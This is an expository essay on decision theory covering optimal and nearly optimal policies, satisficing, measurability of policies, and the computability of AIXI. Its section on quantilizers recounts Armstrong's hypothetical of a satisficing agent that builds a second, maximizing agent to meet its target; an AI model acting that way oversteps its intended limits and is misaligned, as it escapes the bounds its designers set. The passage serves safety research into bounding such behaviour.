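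Replacing proofs with probabilities does not solve the problem by itself. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic logic by Paul Christiano and colleagues is open to almost the same paradox. So are agents that use reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. Let bₙ be the oracle's probability that agent n or a later agent presses. Suppose agent n must press if bₙ₊₁ is below 1, and otherwise may press or wait. If bₙ were below 1, then bₙ₊₁ would be too, since it covers fewer agents. Agent n would then have to press, making bₙ equal to 1, a contradiction. So every bₙ is 1, which leaves each agent free to wait, and the oracle's answers remain consistent even if nobody ever presses. As with v = max(1, v), each condition links one step only to the next, so a payment that never arrives violates none of them.

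Fallenstein suggested requiring utility to depend continuously on the agents' actions, so that very late actions can change it only slightly, and then trying to prove that agents with reflective oracles act optimally. The continuity requirement excludes the undiscounted button, because pressing at later and later steps converges to never pressing, but the value stays at 1 instead of approaching the value of never pressing. It also excludes some objectives that people might want to keep, because it implies that for some finite time t, a flourishing civilization that lasts until t and then dies out is almost as good as one that lasts forever.

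## What does settling for a nearly best policy leave open?

Even when no policy is best, some policy is nearly best from a given starting state s, as long as V(s), the supremum of the policies' values from s, is finite. For any ε > 0, however small, V(s) − ε is below the supremum, so at least one policy is worth more than V(s) − ε and is therefore ε-optimal from s. This holds without compactness, continuity or discounting, so it covers the waiting problem, the undiscounted cake problem and Hordijk and Tijms's growing rewards.

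A single policy can also be ε-optimal from every state. The agent picks an ε-optimal policy for each starting state, remembers where it started, and follows the policy it picked for that state. With uncountably many states, the combined policy must also be measurable. But policies with nearly the same value can behave very differently.

### What fits within the margin

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. No policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so ε = 1 is only 1% of the largest possible value. Even so, an agent can follow an optimal policy for 459 steps, then do anything at all, and still meet the standard, because the rewards after step 459 can add at most 100 × 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 0.992, to a policy's value. A smaller ε only delays the point after which any behavior is acceptable. Each tenfold reduction adds about 229 steps, so that point is step 688 for ε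 = 0.1 and step 917 for ε = 0.01.

The agent can also use its margin to take risks. A 1% chance of losing every reward from the start lowers its expected total by at most 1% of 100, which is 1. If the danger comes only after 230 steps, the agent can accept a 10% chance of losing everything, because the remaining rewards are then worth less than 10. It can also keep choosing slightly worse actions forever. If each action falls at most 0.01 short of the best one available, the total shortfall is at most 0.01 × 100 = 1.

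A stricter standard requires the policy to be ε-optimal from every state the agent reaches, not only from the start. This excludes the collapse after step 459, but it still allows a steady risk. Suppose the agent could safely collect 1 at every step, but accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin each time. Until ruin comes, its policy is always worth

1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9999) ≈ 99.02,

which is within 1 of the best possible value. Yet the chance of ruin within 10,000 steps is 63%, and in the long run ruin is certain.

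### Nearly best policies can need a memory

When the goal is to reach a target state and there are only countably many states, some nearly best policies are simple. Donald Ornstein proved in 1969 that for every ε > 0, a single stationary policy without randomization is then ε-optimal from every state. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues point out in *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* that his result does not carry over to uncountably many states.

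Stationary policies can fail completely. In *An Example in which Stationary Strategies are not Adequate* (1975), Dubins and Sudderth constructed a gambling problem in which a player can reach the goal from every state with probability as close to 1 as she likes, but there is a state from which every stationary policy reaches it with probability 0. In *On the Adequacy of Stationary Plans for Gambling Problems* (1977), they showed that stationary policies do suffice when the player may stop at any time, the states are points in Euclidean space, and every gamble other than stopping has a probability density. Whether stationary policies suffice without the last two assumptions remained open until *Stationary plans need not be uniformly adequate for leavable, Borel gambling problems* (1988) showed that they need not.

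If the agent must visit some set of states infinitely often, which computer scientists call a Büchi objective, memory can matter even with countably many states. Suppose an agent must return home infinitely often. Each time it is home, it chooses a number i and takes a trip that leads to a dead end with probability 1/2ⁱ and otherwise back home.

An agent that always chooses 10 has a 38% chance of surviving 1,000 trips but no chance of surviving forever. The same is true of every other stationary policy's long-run prospects, because its risk per trip is fixed, so it eventually fails with probability 1. But an agent that chooses 8, then 9, then 10 and so on faces a total risk of at most 1/256 + 1/512 + … = 1/128, so it keeps returning home forever with probability above 99%. It has to know how many trips it has made, which it can work out from a clock because every trip takes two steps. No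 policy is optimal, because the first trip always carries some risk.

Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2026) give this example in *No good Markov strategies for Büchi objectives in countable MDPs*. They also report that if a Büchi objective has an optimal policy, some stationary policy is optimal. So a nearly best policy can be more complicated than a best one.

In a harder example by the mathematician Theodore Hill, trip i reaches a target with probability 1/2ⁱ and a dead end with probability 1/3ⁱ, and otherwise brings the agent home with nothing. The agent must reach targets infinitely often. If it makes trips 1, 2, 3, … once each, it avoids the dead ends with positive probability, but it expects to reach at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 target, so it has no chance of reaching infinitely many. It should instead make a batch of 2ⁱ attempts at trip i before moving on to trip i + 1. It then reaches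 about one target per batch on average, and its risk of hitting a dead end in batch i is at most (2/3)ⁱ. Starting with batch 15 keeps the total risk below 0.7%.

### A process in which a clock does not help

In both examples, a Markov policy, which looks only at the current state and the time, can be ε-optimal. Hill asked in 1979 whether an ε-optimal Markov policy always exists for Büchi objectives with countably many states. He proved that one does if only finitely many states offer a choice, but Kiefer and colleagues showed that one doesn't always exist in general.

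Their process works like an endless row of mazes. The agent enters maze n with probability 1/n and otherwise skips it. Maze n has n levels. On each level the agent comes to two doors, one after the other, and finds each one open with probability 0.7. It can walk past an open door or go through it. Going through leads to ruin with probability 1/(n² + 1) and otherwise to the level below, which has two doors of its own. When the agent finishes there, it continues from the door it went through. Each door on the lowest level has a goal state behind it, and the agent must visit goal states infinitely often.

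A good policy goes through every open door until it has reached one goal state in the current maze, and then walks past all the other doors in that maze. Two calculations show that it works:

- If u is the chance of missing every goal state in a very deep maze, then u = (0.3 + 0.7u)², because the agent must fail at both doors. The relevant solution is u = (3/7)², or about 0.18, and shallower mazes are easier. Leaving ruin aside, the agent therefore reaches a goal state in maze n with probability at least 0.81/n. These probabilities have an infinite sum, so it reaches infinitely many goal states.
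- The agent goes through at most n doors on average in maze n. Its risk there is at most n/(n² + 1), and since it enters the maze with probability 1/n, the maze adds at most 1/(n² + 1) to its total risk. If it ignores all doors in the first 100 mazes, the rest add less than 1/100.

The supremum is therefore 1. To follow this policy, the agent needs one bit of memory, which records whether it has already reached a goal state in the current maze.

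A stationary policy lacks this bit. When the agent stands at the second door on a level, its state is the same whether or not it found a goal state behind the first, so it must act the same way in both cases. If it always goes in, it will visit far more goal states than it needs. Ignoring ruin, the expected number of visits in maze n is 1.4ⁿ, or about 24,000 in maze 30, where each door carries a 1 in 901 risk of ruin. If it often walks past the second door, it leaves too many mazes without reaching a goal state.

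Kiefer and colleagues prove that under any stationary policy, randomized or not, the chance of ruin in each maze is at least 0.008 times the chance of reaching a goal state safely. Let dₙ be the chance of ruin in maze n and tₙ the chance of safe success. The agent has a chance of avoiding ruin forever only if the sum d₁ + d₂/2 + d₃/3 + … is finite. The bound then makes t₁ + t₂/2 + t₃/3 + … finite too, so the agent reaches goal states in only finitely many mazes. Every stationary policy therefore succeeds with probability 0.

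Adding idle steps to some paths, so that the agent can be in each state at only one particular time, makes a clock useless as well. The state then determines the time, so every Markov policy also succeeds with probability 0.

A designer could avoid the problem by making two copies of each state, one for each value of the bit. Whether a nearly best policy needs memory thus depends partly on what the model includes in the state and partly on the goal. *Transience in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that must not visit any state infinitely often. For this goal a stationary ε-optimal policy always exists, even when no policy is optimal. In the paper's example, fair coin tosses move an agent up and down an endless ladder. The agent can get off at rung i with a 1/2ⁱ risk of failure, and it fails if it stays on the ladder forever. Getting off at rung 10 is a stationary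 policy that succeeds with probability above 99.9%. The agent doesn't need to remember how long it has waited, because the risk depends only on the rung.

### When should one drink a wine that always improves?

In a 1983 paper, the philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter wine. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) retells the example with a wine that gets better forever, so the owner has to choose when to drink it. If the wine is worth 1 − 1/t after t years, this is the waiting problem again. If the owner accepts any value within 0.01 of 1, the earliest acceptable date is the hundredth year, but there is no latest date, so waiting a century and waiting a million years are both acceptable.

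Philosophers disagree about whether any choice here is rational. Tucker's *How to Think About Satisficing* describes a genie who grants any degree of well-being you ask for. Roy Sorensen holds that any request is irrational because a better one was available. On this view, the situation is a dilemma in which you cannot avoid choosing badly. Pollock, Michael Slote, David Schmidtz and others hold that it is rational to ask for some arbitrarily high degree.

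Sorensen applies a familiar standard consistently, since we normally call it irrational to take an option one knows to be worse than another. But if his view provides only this standard, it makes a request for one good day and a request for a thousand good years equally irrational. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest ranking choices instead of asking which of them are rational. Asking for two years of life is then better than asking for one, and asking for three is better still. Sorensen could accept this ranking and still call every choice on it irrational. The two views would then differ over whether to blame the person who chooses, but neither would determine what she should ask for.

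Arntzenius and colleagues also consider the advice to "pick a large number". This is useful if utility has an upper bound. For example, if y years of life have utility y/(y + 100), the utility of 9,900 years is within 0.01 of the supremum. But they conclude that if each year adds the same utility, the advice makes sense only relative to an arbitrary threshold.

If the agent can reconsider at every step, even a threshold may not ensure that it ever produces anything. *Infinity in ethics* (Vallentyne 2001), an article in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an agent that, at each time n, can either produce n units of value and nothing afterwards, or postpone. A theory that requires it to maximize or almost maximize at each step requires it to postpone every time, so it never produces anything. A theory that requires only 100 units permits it to stop at time 100, but also permits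 it to postpone then and at every later time, because more than 100 units are still available.

Vallentyne thinks the only way out is probably to apply the threshold to whole strategies. "Produce value at time 150" then passes the threshold, and "always postpone" fails it. This leaves unexplained why an agent at time 150 should keep to its strategy when postponing once more would be better. Eve faces the same difficulty with Satan's Apple.

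Pollock later argued that real-world agents are almost always in this position. In *Against Optimality*, he considers an office robot that must deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivery to office 1 is worth 10, delivery to office 2 is worth 9, and recharging the battery is worth 3. Delivering to office 1 beats delivering to office 2, but delivering to office 2 and then recharging is worth 12 and beats both. Delivering to office 1 and then recharging is better still, and the robot can usually find another useful task to add. So if it may adopt a plan only when no competing plan is better, it can hardly ever adopt one.

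Pollock proposes that the agent judge each small plan by what it contributes to a master plan for everything it intends to do. He notes in a summary of his book on the subject that there may be no best master plan either. The agent can therefore only keep improving the plan it has, and what it does depends on which improvements it finds before it has to act.

### Good enough

One way to choose a threshold is to ask how much the agent wants. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean seeking a satisfactory result instead of the best one. His examples include firms that aim for a satisfactory profit. If such a firm knows of several options that meet its aim, it still takes the best one.

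Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, goes further and argues that a person can rationally turn down something better that is freely available. For example, after a good lunch, you might decline a free snack next to your desk even though you would enjoy it. You decline because you are fine as you are, not because you are on a diet or worried about spoiling your dinner.

One could object that the snack is not really good for you if you don't want it. Slote replies with a case with higher stakes. In a fairy tale, someone with a single wish asks for enough money to live comfortably. He admits that a larger sum would make him better off, but repeats his request when asked whether he is sure. Philip Pettit pointed out that such a person may fear offending whoever grants the wish, or being corrupted by wealth, and so may be seeking what is best for him after all. Slote accepts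 that this is sometimes the explanation but sees no reason to think it always is. He adds that someone who can wish for any sum, and is unsure how much further money would benefit him, can hardly name the optimal sum.

Tucker distinguishes two kinds of people who settle for less. Mary wants as much of something good as she can get but accepts less because of another consideration, such as someone else's rights or the lack of a best option. Suzy wants only a certain amount, for its own sake. If the genie limited his offer to 10,000 years of life, Mary would ask for all 10,000, while Suzy might still ask for 500.

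Only Suzy is a satisficer in Tucker's sense, and he argues that cases like the genie's offer support Mary's kind of settling but not Suzy's. Critics of satisficing hold that a better option always gives a person some reason to take it, and that only a competing reason can justify refusing. Of the two, only Mary has such a reason. Tucker rejects this objection and two others, but he also finds no good positive argument for satisficing, and calls the result a kind of stalemate. An unlimited offer gives Mary a reason to settle for less than she could have, but it doesn't determine how much less.

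### Quantilizers

Satisficing also appeals to people who worry about what a powerful artificial agent would do to get the highest possible score. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued against relying on it. Suppose an agent must fill at least 95 of 100 orders on average. It can fill 96 by ordinary work, or it can build a second agent that does everything possible to fill as many as it can. Both options meet the threshold, the second by a wider margin. Armstrong identified a more basic problem in *Satisficers' undefined behaviour* (2015). A threshold divides options into acceptable and unacceptable ones, but doesn't determine which acceptable option the agent takes. A satisficer therefore won't necessarily do the minimum needed to reach its goal, even though people imagine it will.

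Choosing at random among the acceptable options doesn't solve this by itself, because the result depends on how the designer lists them. If the list contains 10 ways of doing ordinary work and 1,000 ways of building the second agent, a uniform choice leads to building the second agent 99% of the time.

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposed drawing an action at random from a distribution that one already trusts, such as a record of what people do in the same situation. A quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until their probabilities under this base distribution add up to a chosen fraction q, and samples from those in proportion to their base probabilities. For example, if the base distribution contains 1,000 equally likely actions and q = 0.01, the quantilizer chooses each of the ten best with probability 1/10. If actions tie at the cutoff, it needs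 a further rule to order them.

Let π(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. It is b(a)/q for actions above the cutoff and 0 for those below. If the cutoff falls within an action, only part of that action's base probability counts. In every case, π(a) ≤ b(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Then

Σ π(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ b(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, and the designer doesn't need to know what the costs are. If people in the same situation cause a disaster once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000 times. But if they cause one once in 50 times, the bound is larger than 1 and guarantees nothing.

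No rule that gives the same protection has a higher expected utility than a quantilizer. A rule satisfies the bound for every possible cost only if it takes each action a with probability at most b(a)/q, because a cost that arose only from an action over that limit would violate the bound. A quantilizer gets the most utility within these limits by giving the best actions their maximum probability first.

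A quantilizer can also act when there is no best option. In the waiting problem, suppose the base distribution stops at step t with probability 1/2ᵗ, and let q be 1/8. The best eighth of this distribution is stopping at step 4 or later, so the quantilizer stops at step 4 with probability 1/2, at step 5 with probability 1/4, and so on. Its expected reward is about 0.79, compared with 0.31 for the base distribution. If the base distribution instead stops with probability 1% at each step, a quantilizer with the same q waits about 207 steps or more. How long it waits therefore depends on the base distribution and q.

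The protection weakens quickly if an agent quantilizes each decision separately. After n decisions, the probability of a particular sequence of actions can be up to 1/qⁿ times its base probability. With q = 1/2, this factor exceeds a million after 20 decisions. Quantilizing once over complete policies keeps the factor at 1/q, but a policy that is good throughout may be so rare in the base distribution that the quantilizer will seldom find it.

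Vanessa Kosoy addressed repeated decisions in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018), where the unknown cost is a penalty on the rewards. There is always an optimal Markov policy, and with ordinary discounting there is an optimal stationary one. Kosoy also gave an algorithm that finds such a policy in polynomial time, so the problem is not fundamentally harder than ordinary maximization.

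## Can the best choices in all states be joined into one measurable policy?

An agent that has found a good action for every state can combine them into one rule: in each state, take the action found for it. If there are finitely or countably many states, this rule is a good policy. But if there are uncountably many, such as all the numbers between 0 and 1, the rule can be so irregular that it has no expected value, and then the objective can't rank it against other policies.

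### Why a policy must be measurable

An expected value is an average weighted by probabilities, and not every set of states has a probability. *Non-Measurable Sets* (2023) explains that a probability distribution covers only the sets in a chosen collection, called measurable sets. On the number line, the usual choice is the *Borel sets*, the smallest collection that contains all intervals, the complement of each of its members, and the union of any countable list of its members. Most sets with a simple description are Borel.

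Suppose the state is drawn uniformly at random from [0, 1). Action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 0 gives nothing. If a policy takes action 1 in a set N of states and action 0 elsewhere, its expected reward is the probability of N.

We can build a set with no probability by sorting the numbers into groups, where two numbers share a group if their difference is rational, and forming a set N with exactly one number from each group. Shifting N by every rational number from 0 up to but not including 1, and moving numbers that reach 1 or more back by 1, gives countably many copies that do not overlap and together fill the whole interval. If N had a probability, every copy would have the same one, and the copies' probabilities would add up to 0 or to infinity. The total must be 1, so N has no probability and the policy has no value.

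Bertsekas and Shreve, in *Mathematical Issues in Dynamic Programming*, mention that extending the integral to all functions would give such policies a value. But two natural extensions can give different values. Approximating N by Borel sets that contain it gives the policy a positive value, while approximating it by Borel sets inside it gives 0. The more common solution is to admit only measurable policies. A policy is measurable if, for every Borel set of actions, the states in which it chooses an action from that set form a measurable set.

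### Where dynamic programming needs a selection

Bertsekas and Shreve use a problem with two stages to show where the difficulty arises. The agent starts in state s₀ and takes an action, which together with chance determines the next state s₁. It then takes a second action a and receives a reward r(s₁, a). A policy consists of a rule μ₀ for the first action and a rule μ₁ for the second. Dynamic programming works backwards, by finding the best achievable reward in each possible s₁ and then choosing the first action that makes its expected value as large as possible. This gives the right answer if

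sup over μ₀ and μ₁ of E[r(s₁, μ₁(s₁))] = sup over μ₀ of E[sup over a of r(s₁, a)].

The right-hand side takes the supremum over second actions inside the expected value, which is an integral, instead of outside it. (Bertsekas and Shreve minimize costs, so they swap an integral with an infimum, the largest number that no policy's cost falls below.)

Maximization and expectation can be swapped only if a policy can choose separately in each state. Suppose s₁ is equally likely to be A or B. In A, action L gives 4 and R gives 0, and in B, L gives 0 and R gives 2. The best rewards in the two states average 3, and an agent that plays L in A and R in B achieves this. If it had to play the same action in both states, it could average at most 2.

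Let V₁(s) be the supremum of r(s, a) over all actions a, assumed finite. No rule μ₁ gives a reward above V₁(s₁), so the left-hand side is at most the right. For the other direction, we choose in each state s an action with reward at least V₁(s) − ε, where ε > 0. The resulting rule has expected reward at least E[V₁(s₁)] − ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, the two sides are equal.

This proof requires V₁ to have an expected value and the chosen actions to form a measurable rule. By the definition of a supremum, each state has a suitable action, but this does not ensure that the rule is measurable. If s₁ has only countably many possible values, the integrals are sums, every rule has an expected value, and the proof works without further conditions.

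### Blackwell's example

In 1965, the statistician David Blackwell showed that both requirements can fail for Borel policies. In Light's version, states and actions are numbers from 0 to 1. The reward is 1 if the pair (s, a) belongs to a certain Borel set B in the unit square, and 0 otherwise. The best achievable reward in state s is therefore 1 if at least one action a puts (s, a) in B. The set E of states with such an action is the *projection* of B onto the state axis.

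Blackwell chose a Borel set B of state-action pairs whose projection E onto the state space is not Borel. The reward is 1 on B and 0 elsewhere, so the best achievable reward is 1 for states in E and 0 for all others. It is therefore not a Borel function of the state, although the reward function, the state space and the action space are all Borel.

Shreve and Bertsekas (1978), in *Alternative Theoretical Frameworks for Finite Horizon Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimal Control*, also cite the example to show that there may be no Borel policy that is nearly optimal in every state. Suppose a Borel policy came within 1/2 of the best achievable reward in every state. Its expected reward would be at least 1/2 in every state in E and 0 in every other state. But the expected reward of a Borel policy, randomized or not, is a Borel function of the state, so E would be a Borel set, which it is not.

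Such a set B can exist. For each action a, the states s with (s, a) in B form a Borel set, but E is the union of these sets over all actions, and a union of uncountably many Borel sets need not be Borel. Henri Lebesgue claimed in 1905 to have proved that projections of Borel sets are always Borel. The Universe of Discourse's *Major screwups in mathematics* (2020) recounts that Andrei Souslin apparently noticed the mistake some years later.

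An example by Nikolai Luzin turns this into a game. Every irrational number between 0 and 1 encodes an endless sequence of positive whole numbers, the terms of its continued fraction. The state encodes a sequence, and the action encodes an endless list of positions in it, from left to right. The agent gets a reward of 1 if each term it picks divides the next one it picks. It can win on the sequence 2, 3, 4, 5, … by picking 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, but it cannot win on the sequence of prime numbers. If the state or the action is rational, the agent always loses.

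Checking a given answer takes countably many divisibility tests, each on two terms, so the winning pairs of sequence and answer form a Borel set. Whether a sequence has any winning answer depends on uncountably many possible answers, and Luzin proved that the set of sequences with a winning answer is not Borel. Every deterministic Borel policy therefore loses on some sequence that the agent could have won.

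### Larger classes of policies

Mathematicians call the projections of Borel sets *analytic*. Every Borel set is analytic, but the complement of an analytic set need not be. A set is *analytically measurable* if it belongs to the smallest collection that contains the analytic sets and is closed under complements and countable unions.

A set is *universally measurable* if, for every probability distribution, it is the union of a Borel set and a set of probability 0. It then has a probability under every distribution, equal to that of the corresponding Borel set. All analytically measurable sets are universally measurable, so the best achievable reward in Blackwell's example has an expected value even though it is not a Borel function.

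Policies are Borel, analytically measurable or universally measurable according to which of these collections contains the sets of states that the definition of a measurable policy refers to. Bertsekas and Shreve state a selection theorem for all three. It covers every Borel reward function and, more generally, every reward function for which the pairs (s, a) with a reward above c form an analytic set, whatever the number c. If the supremum V₁(s) is finite in every state, then for every ε > 0:

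- For any given probability distribution over states, some Borel policy comes within ε of V₁(s) in all states except a set of probability 0.
- Some analytically measurable policy comes within ε of V₁(s) in every state.
- Some universally measurable policy comes within ε of V₁(s) in every state and reaches it exactly wherever any action does.

If the state in Luzin's game is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a Borel policy that points to all the 1s wins with probability 1, because the continued fraction of almost every number contains infinitely many 1s. This policy fails if the state always encodes 2, 3, 4, 5, …, which contains no 1s. A different Borel policy wins in that case, but no single Borel policy wins on every winnable sequence, whereas a universally measurable policy does.

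Shreve and Bertsekas consider policies that work only for almost every state much less appealing than policies that work for every state. "Almost every" is relative to a distribution over states, which people often don't know. The distribution may also change when the system runs repeatedly, and then they have to compute a new policy. Working backwards is harder too, because at each stage they must first find a distribution for which a nearly optimal choice in almost every state is good enough.

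Analytically measurable policies avoid this dependence on a distribution. Blackwell, Freedman and Orkin prove in *The Optimal Reward Operator in Dynamic Programming* that problems with any finite number of moves have an ε-optimal policy of this kind. But composing two analytically measurable functions can give a function that is not analytically measurable. This causes difficulty in problems with several stages, because the second action depends on the second state, which depends on the first action.

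Universally measurable functions avoid this defect. *Universally Measurable Policies in Dynamic Programming* shows that when policies can be universally measurable, the Bellman equation holds and ε-optimal policies exist, without restrictions such as a countable state space. *Average-Cost Optimality Results for Borel-Space Markov Decision Processes with Universally Measurable Policies* (Yu, 2021) proves that universally measurable ε-optimal policies also exist for long-run average costs, although they may have to depend on the starting state or the history.

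The larger classes of policies make a difference only when a single policy must be good from every starting state. They do not raise the best value achievable from any one state. Bertsekas and Shreve note that in problems with finitely many stages, for any given starting state, every universally measurable policy has a Borel counterpart with the same value from that state. In Luzin's game, for example, an agent that knows which sequence it will face can memorize one winning list and give it in every state, and this constant rule is Borel.

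If the available actions vary with the state, there may be no Borel policy. Yu (2022), in *On Strategic Measures and Optimality Properties in Discrete-Time Stochastic Control*, notes that this can happen even if the permitted state-action pairs form a Borel set. Each state has at least one permitted action, but every Borel rule violates the constraint in at least one state. A universally measurable policy always exists under these conditions.

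### When Borel policies are enough

The difficulty disappears if the actions form a countable list, even if there are uncountably many states. The best achievable reward is then the supremum of countably many Borel functions, so it is Borel. The agent gets a nearly optimal Borel policy by taking, in each state, the first action on the list whose reward is within ε of the best. If the list is finite, it can take the first action that reaches the maximum.

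With a continuum of actions, a measurable optimal policy exists if the same compact set of actions is available in every state and the reward is upper semicontinuous in state and action together. Take states sₙ that converge to s, each with an action aₙ that gives a reward of at least c. As in the proof of the Weierstrass theorem, a subsequence of these actions converges to an available action that gives at least c in state s. The states in which the agent can get at least c therefore form a closed set, and closed sets are Borel. If actions are numbers, taking the smallest best action in each state then gives a Borel policy.

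Luzin's game fails this test. In the sequence 2, 3, 4, 5, …, the agent can start its list of powers of 2 as late as it likes and still win. As the list starts later, the number that encodes it converges to 0. But 0 encodes no list, so the reward drops from 1 to 0 at the limit.

Light states an existence theorem for discounted problems, and the optimal stationary policy in it is Borel for the same reason. Freedman (1974) proves in *The Optimal Reward Operator in Special Classes of Dynamic Programming Problems* that a problem with finitely many moves has an optimal Borel policy if the set of states is compact, the constraint set is closed and the reward is upper semicontinuous. Such conditions can be restrictive or hard to verify, so Bertsekas (2012) prefers universally measurable policies in *Measure Theoretic Issues in Dynamic Programming*.

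The state space must also be well behaved. Burgess and Maitra (1992), in *Nonexistence of measurable optimal selections*, constructed a compact, upper semicontinuous problem with a single decision in which every state has an optimal action, but no Borel policy takes an optimal action in every state. Their example uses a function f that is not Borel, although the pairs (s, f(s)) form a Borel subset of the space of all pairs. If f(s) were the only permitted action in each state s, it would be optimal, but the only permitted policy, f, would not be Borel.

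This cannot happen on a *standard* space, one with the same structure as a Borel subset of a complete separable metric space. For any Borel set C of actions, the states with f(s) in C form an analytic set, because they are the projection of a Borel set of state-action pairs. So do the states with f(s) outside C. By Souslin's theorem, a set in a standard space is Borel if both it and its complement are analytic, so f would be Borel. Burgess and Maitra's state space is separable and metric but not standard. Bertsekas and Shreve note that standard spaces include any "reasonable" subset of Euclidean space, so the example mainly shows why a theorem should state this assumption.

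### Opponents and the axioms of set theory

Borel policies are less adequate when the agent faces an opponent. A Borel version of a universally measurable policy may perform badly in some situations. This doesn't matter if those situations have probability 0, but Yu points out that an opponent may be able to make them likely. If an opponent in Luzin's game can present any winnable sequence, no Borel policy guarantees the agent a positive chance of winning, because the policy would have to win with at least that probability on every sequence in E. A universally measurable policy can guarantee a win.

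Adding an opponent also raises questions that the standard axioms of set theory, ZFC, cannot settle. Suppose that in state s the agent chooses action a, the opponent replies with b, and the opponent wins if (s, a, b) belongs to a Borel set. The pairs (s, a) for which the opponent has a winning reply form an analytic set, so the safe pairs, for which the opponent has none, form the complement of an analytic set. The set of states in which the agent has a safe action is the projection of that complement. Yu reports that ZFC can neither prove nor disprove that some complement of an analytic set in the unit square has a projection that is not universally measurable. If such a projection exists, then under some distribution over states the value of the corresponding game has no expectation, even though the rules of the game are Borel.

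Yu therefore adds the axiom of *analytic determinacy*. It concerns games in which two players take turns naming whole numbers forever, and a set built from analytic sets determines which sequences win. Under the axiom, one player has a winning strategy in each of these games. Yu uses it to prove that the agent has a universally measurable ε-optimal policy in a class of problems where the agent does not observe the opponent's actions. This policy is exactly optimal from every state where an optimal policy exists. Yu mentions that Maitra and Sudderth avoided the measurability problem by using finitely additive probabilities.

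### Agents with finitely many distinguishable inputs

A sensor with 16-bit readings can report only 65,536 values. An agent that relies on it has finitely many possible histories after any number of steps, and countably many in total. Every rule on a countable set of histories is Borel, so none of these difficulties affects the agent's choice of policy, even if the state of the world varies continuously. The expected values exist as long as each reading corresponds to a measurable set of states.

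Selection theorems still matter for proofs about continuous models, which researchers use for inventories, prices and savings. But a finite agent can't always approximate a good measurable policy in such a model. Suppose the state is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if it names the state exactly and 0 otherwise. The reward is upper semicontinuous and the actions form a compact set, so an optimal Borel policy exists, which is to name the state. An agent whose sensor has finitely many possible readings names the exact state with probability 0, so its expected reward is 0 however precise the sensor is.

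If the reward for naming a in state s is instead 1 − |a − s|, an agent that can distinguish 1,000 equal intervals loses at most 0.0005 by naming the midpoint of the interval that contains s. Both problems have the same optimal Borel policy, but only the second reward is continuous.

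## Does the universal agent AIXI have a best policy, and can it be computed?

Measurability causes no problems for an agent with finitely many actions and percepts, but there may be no program that computes a good policy for it. The standard example is AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI has unlimited computing time and initially assumes only that some program could generate its environment.

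### How AIXI is defined

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a program could simulate, including random ones and ones that respond to the whole history. Each environment ν starts with a weight proportional to

2^(−K(ν)),

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates ν. Ten extra bits therefore reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. Averaging the environments' predictions with these weights gives a mixture, ξ, which assigns a probability to every sequence of percepts given the agent's actions.

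AIXI is a policy that maximizes expected discounted reward in ξ. It needs no separate rule for learning, because environments that predict the percepts badly lose weight as the history grows. AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the prior ξ, though others may get more reward in particular environments (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026).

Lattimore and Hutter's existence theorem covers the mixture ξ, which is itself an environment, so ξ has an optimal policy when there is discounting and there are finitely many actions and percepts. There may be several optimal policies, and Leike and Hutter (2017) point out in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that AIXI is then not uniquely defined.

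### Other horizons and utilities

If AIXI's objective depends only on its first m steps, an optimal policy exists because there are only finitely many ways to act in m steps. If the horizon is infinite and there is no discounting, an optimal policy may not exist. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) illustrates this with the waiting problem.

They also replace the discounted sum of rewards with a general utility function, which assigns a number to each complete history. They prove that an optimal policy exists if this function is continuous, meaning that histories that agree for long enough have similar utilities. The undiscounted waiting problem does not meet this condition. Because the set of histories is compact, continuity also keeps utility bounded, which rules out the divergent expected utilities that unbounded functions can have under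 universal priors.

### Exact ties

A function is limit computable if some program produces a sequence of guesses that converges to the right value. The program can be stopped at any time, but there may be no way to tell whether its current guess is close. For example, a program can guess that another program will run forever and change its guess if that program halts. Its guess is eventually right for every program, although no program can decide in finite time, for every program, whether it halts.

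In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary program can approximate it. They first prove that AIXI is never computable in the ordinary sense. Suppose a program computed AIXI's policy. Then another program could simulate it and generate an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent acts as the simulation predicts, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first deviates.

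AIXI would never deviate from its own policy, so it would get no reward. AIXI learns to predict the results of its actions, so the reward it expects from following its policy would fall towards 0. But the environment has a positive prior weight w and has predicted every percept correctly, so AIXI would always expect at least w from deviating. Its policy would therefore stop being optimal once AIXI expected less than w from following it, which is a contradiction.

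Ties make it harder to reach even limit computability. Suppose AIXI must choose between actions α and β, and its designer has told it to choose α in a tie. If a program could calculate both actions' values to any chosen precision, it could choose α until it found that β was better, so it would switch at most once. But AIXI's values are only limit computable, so apparent differences may keep appearing and disappearing forever as the estimates change. The program then never settles on an action, even though both are equally good.

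Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which this difficulty cannot be avoided. In a concrete version, the agent observes a number n that identifies a program. Action β gives a reward of 1 at every later step. The result of action α depends on a hidden number i, which is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8 and so on. If program n halts on input i, α gives the same rewards as β. If not, the environment produces no more percepts.

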